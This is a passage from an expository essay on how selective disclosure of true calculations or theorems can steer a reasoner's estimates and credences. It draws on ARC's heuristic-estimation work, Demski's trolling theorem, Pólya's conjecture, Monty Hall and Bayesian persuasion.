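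The sender can move the receiver's estimate further by proving less about each digit. Christiano and colleagues consider an argument which shows only that the square root of 101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879. The sixth digit could then be 5, 6, 7 or 8, so the receiver's estimate for it should be 6.5. The digit is actually 5, so this partial result moves her total to 92, while a full proof would have moved it to 90.5. If the sender proves only the best possible lower bound for every digit, such as "at least 5" here, her estimate for a digit d becomes the average of the numbers from d to 9, which is (d + 9)/2, and her total rises to (78 + 180)/2 = 129. If he proves only the best upper bounds, it falls to 39. In both cases he proves something about all twenty digits, yet moves her total further than he could by proving some of them exactly.

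### Longer sums and infinite ones

Christiano and colleagues (2022) examine how selecting which terms of a sum to reveal can affect an estimate in general. They use sums whose terms show no pattern, so the receiver can learn about a term only by computing it. Suppose there are three terms, each either +1 or −1, and their values are +1, −1 and −1. The true sum is −1, but the receiver starts with an estimate of 0. A proof that the first term is +1 moves her estimate to 1 and doubles her error. This could happen by bad luck if she chose the term herself, but a sender who knows all three terms can do it on purpose.

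The error in the estimate grows with the number of terms. Suppose a sum has n terms, each +1 or −1, and the signs behave like coin flips. About half the terms are +1, and the total is typically about √n away from zero because most of the terms cancel. If the sender shows only the positive terms, the receiver doesn't see the negative terms that would cancel them, and her estimate rises to about n/2.

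| Number of terms | Typical distance of the sum from zero | Her estimate after seeing only the positive terms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | about 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 500,000 |

In general, if the sum has a standard deviation of ε, selecting which terms to show can produce an error of order ε√n. With n terms of equal size a, ε is a√n, and the hidden half of the terms add up to about an/2, or ε√n/2. The receiver is not safe until she has computed a large fraction of the terms. If she has computed 900,000 of the million terms herself, without selection, the sender can still choose among the last 100,000 and move her estimate by about 50,000, which is fifty times the typical size of the whole sum.

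With some infinite sums, she can always be misled by a choice of which terms to show her. An example is the sum of f(x)/x^(2/3) over x = 1, 2, 3, …, where each f(x) is +1 or −1 with no visible pattern. If the signs behave like independent coin flips, the average square of the sum is 1 + 1/2^(4/3) + 1/3^(4/3) + …, which is about 3.6. The sum is therefore almost surely finite and probably lies within 4 of zero. But the terms shrink so slowly that the positive ones alone add up to infinity, and the negative ones alone to minus infinity.

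The sender can therefore raise her estimate as high as he likes. He needs about 210 positive terms to get it past 10, and about 150,000 to get it past 100. He can then bring it down to −100 with about 1.2 million negative terms, and raise it again with unused positive terms. He can keep her estimate from ever settling, even though every term is correct and she remembers them all.

The sender can swing her estimate even when she can prove that the answer lies within a fixed range. Christiano and his co-authors cut the sum off at −1 and 1, so that any total above 1 counts as 1 and any total below −1 counts as −1. She can prove that the answer lies between these limits. Suppose the sender shows her negative terms that add up to −100. The answer can then be above −1 only if the terms she has not seen add up to more than 99. The standard deviation of their sum is less than 2, so she considers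 this extremely unlikely, and her estimate drops below −0.99. Her estimate rises above 0.99 once he has shown her enough positive terms to bring the total to 100, and he can repeat this cycle forever.

The bound keeps her estimate between −1 and 1, but the sender can still move it from almost one end of that range to the other. Her credence that the sum is positive can change along with it, from below 1% to above 99%.

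### Which quantities are vulnerable

Christiano and colleagues (2022) believe that only "poorly behaved" quantities cause this problem, though they do not yet know how to define them. They suggest that the distinction may resemble the standard one between infinite sums that stay finite when every minus sign becomes a plus and those that do not. If we replace x^(2/3) with x² in the example, the sum stays finite under this change. Once the receiver has computed the first ten terms, the remaining terms total less than 0.1 even if they all have the same sign, so no selection among them can move her estimate by more than that.

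This seems a reasonable guess about which estimates eventually settle, but it is less reassuring about finite sums. Her estimate of any finite sum settles once she has computed all of it. Until then, if the sum has many unrelated terms of similar size, someone who chooses which terms to show her can badly mislead her. Counts and averages over large numbers of cases often have this form.

Much of their project depends on the guess. They want an estimator that, given a good argument such as the one about twin primes, stays near the right value however many misleading arguments a sender adds. They think this is achievable for twin primes, because a large change to that estimate would be a major discovery in number theory. For a long patternless sum, though, only an argument that includes most of the calculation gives this protection.

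The center's later work mostly avoids the problem by not relying on arguments from a hostile source. *Competing with sampling* proposes that every neural network has a short explanation that lets an estimator match the accuracy of random sampling in about the same time. The explanation has to work on average over random questions, not over "adversarially selected" ones. In one version, a program builds the explanation while the network is trained, and the estimator may have to use some of the explanation's claims without being able to check them. That may be acceptable if the program serves the receiver's aims, but a sender with his own aims could exploit this reliance on unchecked claims.

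In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) present a method that uses no outside arguments, so a sender has none to select. It estimates the average output of a simple neural network with random weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The method works through the weights layer by layer, using a fixed rule for which correlations to track. They prove that for sufficiently wide networks and small enough errors, it reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it sometimes beat sampling by a factor of more than 100. But the guarantee is an average over random weights, so it does not cover a network that someone picked because the method fails on it.

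Christiano described the broader plan in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an essay by Matolcsi, a former researcher at the center. The estimator now has a computing budget as well as a set of arguments, and it should be accurate without any arguments when the quantity is chosen at random. Only quantities with special structure need an explanation. A receiver who can use her own budget to compute terms she picks depends less on the sender, although he may still be able to compute far more terms of a long sum than she can.

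Matolcsi doubts that anyone can create a formal language for all heuristic arguments in mathematics, and calls the prospect "truly frightening". Mathematicians have long used such arguments without one. Until someone succeeds, a receiver has to judge informally which arguments deserve weight.

### Pólya's conjecture

True calculations can mislead people even when nobody selects them. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya considered whether, for every n from 2 onwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Up to 20, twelve numbers have an odd number of prime factors and eight have an even number. Pólya showed that if this pattern always held, the Riemann hypothesis would follow.

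Every value that mathematicians had checked fitted Pólya's conjecture, but in 1958 C. Brian Haselgrove proved that it fails for some n. The smallest such n is 906,150,257. A sender could therefore show a receiver more than 906 million cases in which the conjecture holds. A receiver who took them for a fair sample would become almost certain of a false generalization. Before 1958, mathematicians could have made the same mistake without a sender, because they naturally start with small numbers, which are not a fair sample of all numbers.

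The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) applies the presumption of independence to these same numbers. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score up to 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The default estimate is 0, and each score the receiver computes shifts it by only 1/2³⁰. The essay warns that this estimator could have "terrible performance" if the scores are related in some way she doesn't know about, but argues that there must then be a further argument that would correct her estimate. Christiano (2026) makes a similar bet in *Returning to ARC*, that all computational phenomena have good explanations.

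Pólya's conjecture is that the running total of these scores never rises above zero after n = 1. If the scores behave like independent coin flips, the total will rise above zero infinitely often with probability 1, however far it has fallen. A receiver who presumes independence would therefore have been sure from the start that the conjecture was false, and 906 million confirming cases would not have changed her mind. She would have been right, but checked cases alone could not have persuaded her even if the conjecture had been true.

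## Steering belief in a conjecture by proving chosen theorems

Pólya's theorem that his conjecture implies the Riemann hypothesis might have changed that receiver's credence, although checked cases could not have. Suppose a receiver in 1919 gave the conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis credence 1/2 each and saw no connection between them, so that each of the four combinations of truth values had credence 1/4. Pólya's theorem rules out the combination in which his conjecture is true and the Riemann hypothesis is false. The conjecture is true in only one of the three remaining combinations, so her credence in it falls to 1/3.

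She moved towards the truth because the conjecture is false, but the calculation didn't depend on that. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016), Abram Demski proves that a sender can repeat this kind of step as often as he likes. If the receiver's credences are computable and she conditions on each theorem he proves to her, he can push her credence in almost any unsettled sentence as close to 0 or 1 as he wants, whether or not the sentence is true, a process Demski calls trolling.

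### Halving the odds

Demski credits the simplest version of the proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant, first author of *Logical Induction*. Suppose the sender wants her to doubt a sentence x. He looks for a theorem y of Peano arithmetic to which she would give a probability of at most 1/2 if she supposed that x were true, so that P(y | x) ≤ 1/2. Then he proves "x implies y" to her. This is always a true theorem, because y follows from the axioms alone and therefore also from the axioms together with x, even if x has nothing to do with y.

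The implication is false only if x is true and y is false. When she conditions on it, she removes those cases, which hold at least half of her credence in x, and keeps every case in which x is false. Her new odds on x are therefore

P(x and y) / P(not-x) = P(y | x) × P(x) / P(not-x) ≤ ½ × P(x) / P(not-x).

If she starts at 1/2 and each theorem exactly halves the odds, her credence falls as follows.

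| Theorems proved | Odds on x | Credence in x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1 to 32 | 1/33 |
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 1/1,025 |

Each step needs a new y, because once she has learned that x implies y, she is certain of y given x. Her credences given x are computable, since the credence for each sentence s is P(s and x) / P(x). No algorithm can separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, so, as with her ordinary credences, some theorem must have a credence of about one half or lower given x. Her credences are still computable after she conditions on "x implies y", so there is always another such theorem to use as the next y.

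If an algorithm can only approximate her credences, the guarantee is 0.51 instead of one half. This hardly helps her, since ten theorems at 0.51 lower her credence from 1/2 to about 1/841.

The trick works only while the sender withholds a proof of y. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have ruled out the one remaining combination in which that hypothesis is false, returning the 1919 receiver's credence in Pólya's conjecture from 1/3 to 1/2. In general, a proof of y makes "x implies y" redundant, so her credence in x becomes P(x | y), as if she had never seen the implication. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) describes a mathematician's beliefs as a network of implications in which proving a consequence raises confidence in its premises. Here the sender proves the implication but withholds the proof of y, which would raise her confidence in x.

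### Raising the odds again

To raise her credence in x, the sender applies the same method to not-x. He finds a theorem y to which she gives credence of at most 1/2 conditional on not-x, and proves "not-x implies y". This removes at least half of her credence in not-x and none of her credence in x, so the odds on x at least double. Ten exact doublings of the odds raise her credence from 1/1,025 back to 1/2, and ten more raise it to 1,024/1,025.

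He can then send her down again, and go on alternating. Demski has the sender insert these extra theorems between the ones the receiver would have learned anyway. She misses nothing from the original sequence, and every addition is true, yet her credence never settles. (This assumes that no step takes her all the way to 0 or 1, where conditioning would leave her stuck.)

The first drop in her credence in x, to 1/1,025, should not surprise her. If x is false, it implies everything, so all ten implications are true. She began with credence 1/2 that x is false, and therefore with credence just over 1/2 that all ten implications were true. The climb back should surprise her much more. Under her initial credences, the chance that all thirty theorems needed to lower her credence to 1/1,025 and then raise it to 1,024/1,025 were true was about 1 in 2,000. Including the theorems needed for a second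 drop to 1/1,025 reduces that chance to about 1 in 2 million.

In *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* (2016), Demski explains why the receiver never learns from the sender's run of luck. The receiver gives credence zero to all the theorems of arithmetic being true together, even though they are. She may still give each theorem substantial credence, just as each toss of a fair coin has an even chance of heads but an endless run of heads has probability zero. If she gave all the theorems together any positive credence, then after conditioning on enough of them she would be over 90% sure of all the rest. Her credences would then separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible. So she keeps treating the sender as "extraordinarily lucky", however long his luck lasts.

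### The axiom of choice

Demski's real-life illustration is the axiom of choice. The axiom says that for any collection of non-empty sets, however large, there is a set containing one member of each, even when no rule exists for picking them. It implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, a theorem that a solid ball can be split into five pieces that can be moved to form two balls of the original size. Someone who finds that absurd may come to doubt the axiom. *It Is Best to Accept the Banach Tarski Paradox* (Wagon, 2017) quotes the physicist Roger Penrose as cautious about the axiom, partly because of its "alarming consequences", of which the paradox is one.

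The mathematician Stan Wagon, who co-wrote a book on the paradox, has also made an argument in the opposite direction, with Alan Taylor. The five pieces are so irregular that they have no volume. To get rid of such sets, a mathematician can drop the axiom of choice and assume instead that every set of points has a well-defined volume (possibly zero or infinite). But suppose the real numbers are then sorted into groups, with two numbers in the same group if they differ by a rational number. Each number is in exactly one group and no group is empty, yet under this assumption there are more groups than numbers. Wagon and Taylor consider it obvious that this cannot happen, and take the result as support for the axiom of choice.

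In an invented example, a receiver has credence 0.6 in the axiom of choice and, conditional on the axiom, credence 0.3 that a ball can be divided in this way. She also has credence 0.3 in the combination in which choice fails, every set has a volume, and teams never outnumber players. If a sender shows her only the Banach–Tarski theorem, her credence in the axiom drops to 0.18/0.58, or 0.31. If he shows her only the theorem about teams, it rises to 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. If he shows her both, it becomes 0.18/0.28, or 0.64, which is close to her original 0.6.

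One story is that Banach or Tarski published the paradox to discredit the axiom of choice, which would make one of them a sender in this sense. Urquhart (2011), in *Banach Tarski Paradox/Line*, is very sceptical of this story. In their paper, Banach and Tarski remark only that the theorem "seems perhaps paradoxical", and the Polish mathematicians around Banach used set theory freely.

These consequences differ from the y in Garrabrant's proof. Nobody can prove the Banach–Tarski theorem from the other standard axioms of set theory, so its proof uses the axiom of choice. Demski chose a y that is already a theorem because this guarantees that the implication is true and keeps the mathematics simple. Penrose's reaction is more natural and harder to call a mistake.

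### Learning that a proof exists

In Demski's main version, the receiver conditions on "x is provable" instead of on x. His earlier *Naturalistic Logical Updates* explains why. A reasoner who gets a proof from an outside computer should respond exactly as if she had found it herself, and the fact common to both cases is that a proof exists. To draw the right conclusions from that fact, she needs credences that respect GLS, a logic of provability that includes the principle that whatever is provable is true. An algorithm can work out what follows from what in GLS, so computable credences can obey it completely, although they cannot obey all of arithmetic.

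Demski had constructed credences of this sort. His construction draws sentences at random and keeps each one unless GLS shows it to be inconsistent with those already kept. The receiver's credence in a sentence is the probability that it is kept. Demski had hoped that conditioning on proofs would make such credences converge, but he discovered the trolling theorem, which shows that they do not converge when the proofs come in certain orders.

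The sender now targets the statement that x is irrefutable, meaning that Peano arithmetic does not refute it. He finds a theorem y that she considers at most 50% likely to be irrefutable, given that x is. He proves "x implies y", and she conditions on this implication being provable.

A proof of "x implies y" rules out none of the cases in which x is refutable, because a refutable sentence provably implies everything. If x is irrefutable, y must be too, because a refutation of y combined with the proof of "x implies y" would refute x. The proof therefore eliminates at least half of the probability she gave to x being irrefutable, and the odds that x is irrefutable fall by at least half.

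Her credence in x eventually falls too, though less directly. She believes that whatever is provable is true, so if x is true, it can't be refuted. Her credence in x therefore can't exceed her credence that x is irrefutable. Suppose these start at 0.5 and 0.9. The first theorem may leave her credence in x unchanged. But after ten exact halvings, the odds that x is irrefutable have dropped from 9:1 to 9:1,024, so her credence in x can't be above 0.009.

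In this version, the sender needs her to think that x might be refutable if he is to lower her belief in x, and that x might be provable if he is to raise it. If she is certain that the axioms neither prove nor refute x, the theorem guarantees him nothing. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that the other standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the axiom of choice, so Demski's own illustration fits Garrabrant's version better than this one.

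This protection does not cover every sentence. Demski shows that for some sentences, the receiver will always consider both a proof and a refutation possible. Otherwise an algorithm could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones by waiting until her credence in a proof or in a refutation dropped to zero, and no algorithm can do this. The sender can move her credence in these sentences up and down forever.

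### Which receivers the theorem covers

Demski's title is too sweeping, because Sam Eisenstat later found computable credences that escape trolling by treating each proof as an event in a sequence, as Demski reports in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). The 2016 theorems also depend on several assumptions about the receiver, which real reasoners meet to very different degrees.

The proof assumes that her credences are computable, which looks like the safest assumption, and that she has a definite credence in every sentence of arithmetic. People don't have such complete credences; a mathematician has opinions about a few hundred conjectures but none about most sentences too long to read. If her credences cover only a finite list, as in Garber's model, the list may not contain a suitable y, so the proof fails. The sender can still ask her about a new sentence, but the outcome then depends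 on how she forms a credence on the spot.

The proof also assumes the basic coherence that Garber required, which covers words like "and" and "not" but no deeper mathematics. People can't achieve even this when the sentences are long. A commenter on *An untrollable mathematician illustrated* notes that checking for contradictions at this level can take exponential time, so each extra component can double the work. But incoherence elsewhere in her credences doesn't protect a receiver, because the halving step only requires her to be coherent about x and y, which most people who understand "x implies y" can manage.

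The receiver must also give every theorem a credence above zero. Demski considers this requirement very reasonable and easy to meet. It does seem reasonable, because if she gave a theorem credence zero, she could not condition on it by Bayes's rule without dividing by zero.

The most doubtful assumption is that the receiver is passive. She conditions only on the statement the sender has proved, and does not look for proofs herself or ask why he chose this one. If she already knows the theorem he presents, she has nothing to update on. Demski grants that a receiver who reaches every theorem first, without letting the sender influence where she looks, is safe from him. A colleague also objected that the receiver ignores where her information comes from. Someone who sees coloured balls from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether a stranger picked them at random or by colour.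 Demski agreed that the receiver should be able to model the sender in this way, but in 2016 he had no good account of how.

To be steered this way, a passive receiver must also ignore how the theorem was proved. The easiest proof of "x implies y" is a proof of y with x added as an unused premise. A mathematician who read it would see that x is unused and would also learn that y is true, which cancels the effect. To fool her, the sender would have to hide the proof of y inside a machine-checked proof too long to read, or find a consequence of x whose proof really uses x. Garrabrant's construction is therefore a weak description of professional mathematicians reading each other's papers, and a better one of a program that accepts verified statements and discards their proofs.

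Trolling ends when someone proves or refutes x, because the receiver's credence then goes to 1 or 0 and no further theorem can move it. It may not matter much what she believes about sentences that the axioms never settle, but Demski argues that the sender can also make her arbitrarily wrong about sentences they do settle, for as long as those remain open. If x is a theorem with a very long proof, he can hold her at 1/1,025 for years, and any bets she makes on x in that time will be bad.

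### What it costs to find the theorems

The sender could find a suitable y if he listed the theorems of Peano arithmetic one by one and calculated her credence in each given x. The search is certain to end, but the proof that such a y exists is by contradiction, so it gives no bound on how long the search will take.

If he knows her algorithm, he can do better by adapting the self-referential sentence D described earlier so that it is about her credences on the supposition of x. By running the algorithm on D, he can then prove either D or its negation and use that theorem. Each step therefore takes about as much work as calculating one of her credences and writing out the calculation as a proof. This is easy if she is a simple program whose code he has, but impossible if she is a person, because nobody knows a person's algorithm.

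Demski's follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* (2016), shows that the sender doesn't need to search. The figure of one half affects only how fast her credence falls. Suppose the first theorem cuts her odds on x by 1/2, the second by 1/3, the third by 1/4, and so on. Each theorem has less effect than the last, but after n theorems her odds are only 1/(n + 1) of their original value. Her credence reaches 1/1,025 after 1,023 theorems instead of ten.

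So the sender can go through every theorem y and prove "x implies y" for each. This rules out every case in which x is true and some theorem is false, but no case in which x is false. The receiver gives zero credence to all the theorems holding together, so her credence in x must fall towards zero, whatever computable credences she started with. This procedure works against every receiver of the kind Demski studied, even one who has much more computing power than the sender and tries to predict him. Demski had hoped to find a receiver who could be trolled only by a sender with more computing power than she had.

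The rate remains an open question. The argument does not rule out a receiver for whom the first halving takes longer than the age of the universe, so a sender with a deadline would do better to look for something like the Banach–Tarski paradox.

### Misleading orders without a sender

Demski was less worried about hostile senders than about reasoners who mislead themselves. He describes the troll as "only a personification of a bad proof-order" in a reasoner's own search for theorems. A receiver who happens to discover the surprising consequences of x before learning that they are true will doubt x just as much as if a sender had chosen that order.

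Something close to this happened with Hilbert's tenth problem. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a general method of deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Around 1950 Martin Davis conjectured that for any set of numbers a computer program can list, some polynomial equation with a parameter has solutions exactly when the parameter is in the set. If he was right, no such method could exist. His conjecture also implied that there is a polynomial whose non-negative values are exactly the prime numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich writes in *Hilbert's Tenth Problem* that many researchers considered this an informal argument against the conjecture. The logician Georg Kreisel, reviewing a major advance on the problem, found another consequence of the conjecture "not altogether plausible".

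By then the conjecture depended on finding a single equation with a property that Julia Robinson had identified. Davis recalls in his *Foreword* to Matiyasevich's book on the problem that most people thought such an equation unlikely to exist. Robinson herself became pessimistic and for a while worked towards the opposite answer. In April 1968 she wrote to Davis that her faith in the hypothesis "still hasn't been restored". Matiyasevich found the equation in January 1970, at twenty-two.

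The existence of the polynomial for the primes is therefore a theorem. Mathematicians had learned that x implies y, found y hard to believe, and lowered their credence in x, although both were true. This closely matches Garrabrant's step, except that the proof of the implication really used x and nobody chose it to mislead them. They also had doubts because decades of searching had failed to produce Robinson's equation, which was fair evidence against its existence. The episode doesn't show that they reasoned badly. An implausible consequence is normally a good reason to doubt a conjecture, and it is hard to see what rule would have justified discounting this one.

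### Demski's doubts about his own condition

Within weeks of the theorem, Demski was questioning whether a reasoner with limited computing power should have GLS-coherent credences. His first worry was that she conditions on the provability of x but sees only a page of symbols or the output of a machine. Her credences may allow that her future self will have an apparent proof of x even though x is not provable. She therefore needs some further mechanism to get from seeing a proof to believing that one exists, and Demski suspected that this mechanism could be enough without GLS.

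The second, deeper worry is that a reasoner who expects to respond to proofs in any way other than conditioning will want to change herself, since she expects her future self to act on credences she now disagrees with. He had made this argument himself, but by June 2016 he thought it confused two kinds of trust. Suppose she asks a friend to spend a week on a calculation and intends to adopt whatever probability he reports. She trusts his answer completely, but she cannot say today what it will be for each proof he might find along the way. She can trust her future self in the same way. Conditioning also requires her present credences to determine her response to every proof before she has done any of the thinking.

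Demski considered whether rational agents should have beliefs about such rich logical languages at all, since there are always more consequences to derive, though he expected logic to remain a good target for belief. These doubts don't help a receiver who does condition on theorems, because Garrabrant's version doesn't use GLS. But they remove much of the reason for thinking that she has to condition, which the sender relies on her doing in both versions.

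## What a receiver can infer from knowing that the sender selects

Demski's troll succeeds because the receiver conditions on each theorem without considering why he chose it. The standard Bayesian remedy is for her to also condition on his having shown her this theorem and not another. She can do this if she has credences about what he would have shown her in each possible case.

### Monty Hall and the host's rule

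In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks door 1 of three. A car is behind one door and goats are behind the others. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. If the contestant conditions only on "the car is not behind door 3", she assigns credence 1/2 to each of doors 1 and 2 and has no reason to switch.

But suppose the host always opens a door she did not pick, always reveals a goat, and chooses at random when he has a choice. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he would have opened door 3 only half the time. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 in favour of door 2, and she should switch.

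Read the Sequences' *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* points out that the answer depends on how the host decides which door to open. If he always opens that particular door, whatever is behind it, the remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If he opens a door only when her first pick was right, she should stay with it. The essay also describes a coin that lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, with both biases initially equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips were heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

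| The speaker's rule | Credence that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| He had decided beforehand to report those three flips | 89% |
| He reports three heads, picked at random, if there are at least three | 59% |
| He reports every head and no tails | 6% |

In the last case, she can work out that the other seven flips were tails.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) show that a receiver can safely ignore the sender's rule for choosing what to report if he was equally likely to report the fact in every possibility that fits it. Monty Hall fails this test, because he opens door 3 with probability 1 if the car is behind door 2 and probability 1/2 if it is behind door 1. They prove that the condition is guaranteed, whatever the probabilities, only when no two reports the sender might make can both be true, so that the state of the world determines which one he makes. "Not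 behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" are both true when the car is behind door 1. Theorems are always true together, so a sender who knows several always has a choice.

The contestant can sometimes choose well without knowing the host's exact rule. If he opens door 3 with probability q when the car is behind door 1, her credence in door 1 should be q/(1 + q), which is never above 1/2. Switching therefore never lowers her chance of winning, whatever q is. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for situations like this, where conditioning on the bare fact gives the wrong answer and conditioning on both the fact and how it came to be revealed is problematic. But this contestant already knows a good deal about the host, including that he had to open one of two doors and reveal a goat.

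### The twenty digits with a suspicious receiver

The same remedy works well on the sum of twenty digits, whose true value is 78. A sender who showed only the nine digits that are 5 or more pushed a naive receiver from 90 to 109.5. Now suppose she knows that he shows exactly those digits. The eleven he hid must all lie between 0 and 4, so she counts them as 2 each instead of 4.5:

60 + 11 × 2 = 82.

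Her estimate has fallen, although he showed her nothing but high digits. She expected about ten high digits averaging 7, and he had only nine, averaging less than 7. If he shows exactly the digits below 5, she knows that the nine hidden ones lie between 5 and 9 and average 7:

18 + 9 × 7 = 81.

The two senders want opposite things, and a receiver who knows what each is doing ends up in nearly the same place.

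If she knows only that he has shown the three largest digits, 9, 9 and 8, she learns less. There must be exactly two 9s, and the other eighteen digits, including the 8 he showed, lie between 0 and 8 with at least one 8 among them. Eighteen such digits would average a total of 18 × 4 = 72 without the requirement of an 8. The chance that none of them is an 8 is (8/9)¹⁸, about 0.12, and their average total would then be 18 × 3.5 = 63. The average total when there is at least one 8 is therefore

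(72 − 0.12 × 63) / 0.88 ≈ 73.2,

and her estimate is 18 + 73.2 ≈ 91. A naive receiver would say 102.5.

Her estimate of 91 is still slightly further from the truth than the 90 she started with. She expected exactly two 9s in twenty digits, so the display gave her almost no information, and the little it gave happened to move her estimate in the wrong direction. Because she knows the sender's rule, he can't systematically mislead her, but she still can't recover information that he has withheld.

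A suspicious receiver can also resist a troll's theorem. Suppose she gives x credence 1/2 and considers ten other statements, each 50% likely and all independent of x and one another. The sender proves "x implies y" for one of them. If this was the only implication he could have tried, her odds on x should halve. If instead he checked all ten and picked at random from the implications that hold, she should barely update. When x is false, all ten hold. When x is true, at least one holds unless all ten statements are false, which has probability 1/1,024. He would almost certainly have had something to show her either way, so her odds drop only from 1:1 to 1,023:1,024. Demski's troll has an unlimited supply of theorems, and a receiver who knew this would hardly react to one of his implications.

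### Reading silence as bad news

In these examples the receiver knows the sender's rule. Economists argue that she often doesn't need to know it, because a sender who is known to be informed cannot gain by hiding anything. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, credit this argument, known as unravelling, to Grossman and Hart (1980) and Milgrom (1981).

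Suppose a receiver is estimating a single digit. The sender knows the digit, wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible, and can either prove the digit or stay silent. If the receiver inferred nothing from silence, her estimate would stay at 4.5, so a sender whose digit was 5 or more would prove it. Silence would then mean a digit from 0 to 4, with an average of 2, so a sender with a 3 or a 4 would prove it too. That leaves 0, 1 and 2, which average 1, so a sender with a 2 would also prove it. Then only 0 and 1 remain, and a sender with a 1 would prove it as well. Only a sender with a 0 has nothing to gain by proving the digit, so the receiver infers 0 from silence.

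This reasoning works only if she is sure that he knows the digit. Kartik and his co-authors note that it fails if he may be uninformed and cannot prove it, an assumption that Dye and Shin introduced into the economic literature. If there is a 50% chance that he calculated the digit, silence lowers her estimate only to about 3.6, and he can safely hide anything from 0 to 3. If the chance is only 10%, silence lowers her estimate to about 4.4, and he can hide a 4 as well.

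In mathematics, a sender can show that he has a proof by producing it, but he cannot show that he lacks one. Suppose he wants a receiver to believe a conjecture to which she gives credence 1/2, and would certainly show her a proof if he had one. If she thinks he had a 90% chance of finding a proof if the conjecture is true, his silence should lower her credence to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. If she thinks the chance was 1%, it should lower her credence only to 49.7%. This is why the long absence of a proof of Fermat's last theorem was weak evidence against it.

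She may also be unable to list what he could have shown her. She knows there are twenty digits, so she can count the missing ones. But a conjecture has no fixed list of relevant lemmas, and she can't notice the absence of a lemma she has never thought of. Grünwald and Halpern describe a similar difficulty in a puzzle about Judy Benjamin, a lost soldier whose headquarters radios her a statement about the odds that she is in various areas. To condition properly, Judy would have needed credences about every message headquarters might send and when. She could hardly have known what form those credences should take until she heard the message.

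### When she does not know how much he can compute

Even with a fixed list, what the receiver should infer from a gap depends on the sender's computing power. Suppose the sender shows every digit of 5 or more that he has calculated. The receiver thinks it equally likely that he calculated all twenty digits or that he calculated each one with probability 1/2. He shows the same nine digits as before, which sum to 60.

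If he calculated everything, the hidden digits average 2 and her estimate is 82. If he calculated about half, some hidden digits are high ones he never calculated. A hidden digit is then twice as likely to be low as high, so the average is (2 + 2 + 7)/3 ≈ 3.7 and her estimate is about 100. A sender who calculated everything is about six times as likely to show nine high digits as one who calculated about half, so her overall estimate is close to 85. Because her estimate is higher when she thinks he calculated less, a sender with a lot of computing power can gain by seeming to have little.

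Arieli and Stewart's *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2026) studies a related problem in which the receiver does not know how many experiments the sender can run. The sender designs the experiments in private, sees the results, and discloses whichever he likes, but he cannot fake any. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the receiver adopts it only if her credence that it is good is at least 3/4. If the sender could commit to reporting the result of one experiment, he could get the product adopted 2/3 of the time.

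Suppose that after each experiment there is a 50% chance that the sender can run another. In the equilibrium that Arieli and Stewart construct, he repeats a test that every good product passes and that a bad one passes 20% of the time. He then shows the receiver one pass if he has any. If she treated it as the result of a single test, her credence would rise to 1/1.2, or 83%. But with repeated tries, a bad product gets at least one pass 1/3 of the time, so her credence rises only to 1/(1 + 1/3), exactly 75%, and she adopts. Her inference is correct, and he still gets her to adopt in 2/3 of cases.

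The paper proves that this holds much more generally. If the sender can always run at least one experiment, and the receiver has a response he likes no better than the ones he is aiming for, he can do as well as he could with full commitment. So her suspicion limits him to what he could have achieved openly, but not to less. That suspicion is still useful to her, because if she took a pass at face value, he could switch to a test that a third of bad products pass and get adoption 75% of the time.

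The result does not transfer directly to proofs. Arieli and Stewart's receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender ran, but she knows the probability of each number and can work out how often a bad product would pass. To judge a lemma the same way, she would need to know how often the sender would have found it if the conjecture were false, and she may have no good way to work that out.

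### Whether her average credence must equal her prior

In the courtroom, the judge's later credences had to average to her prior. The same algebra holds for a receiver who is uncertain about mathematics, as long as she has credences about everything the sender might do, including staying silent, and conditions on what he does. In Garber's example, the average was too high only because the receiver ignored the sender's silence, even though his silence meant that the derivation had failed.

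The receiver takes this average using her own credences, and someone who knows more will expect something different. Kartik and colleagues prove a theorem about two Bayesians who have different priors on a claim but agree on how likely each result of an experiment is if the claim is true and if it is false. Each expects the experiment to move the other's credence towards their own prior, and expects a more informative experiment to move it further. For example, if the receiver has credence 0.2 in the claim and the sender has 0.8, the sender expects an informative experiment to raise the receiver's credence.

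| Accuracy of the test | Her later credence, on average, as she expects | As he expects |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Right 95% of the time | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Always right | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In the limiting case, the sender has calculated the answer and has a credence of 1 or 0. If he knows that a conjecture is true, he can predict that honest evidence will raise the receiver's credence on average. If he also knows what each piece of evidence is, he can predict her reaction exactly. His ability to make these predictions doesn't mean that she has reasoned badly.

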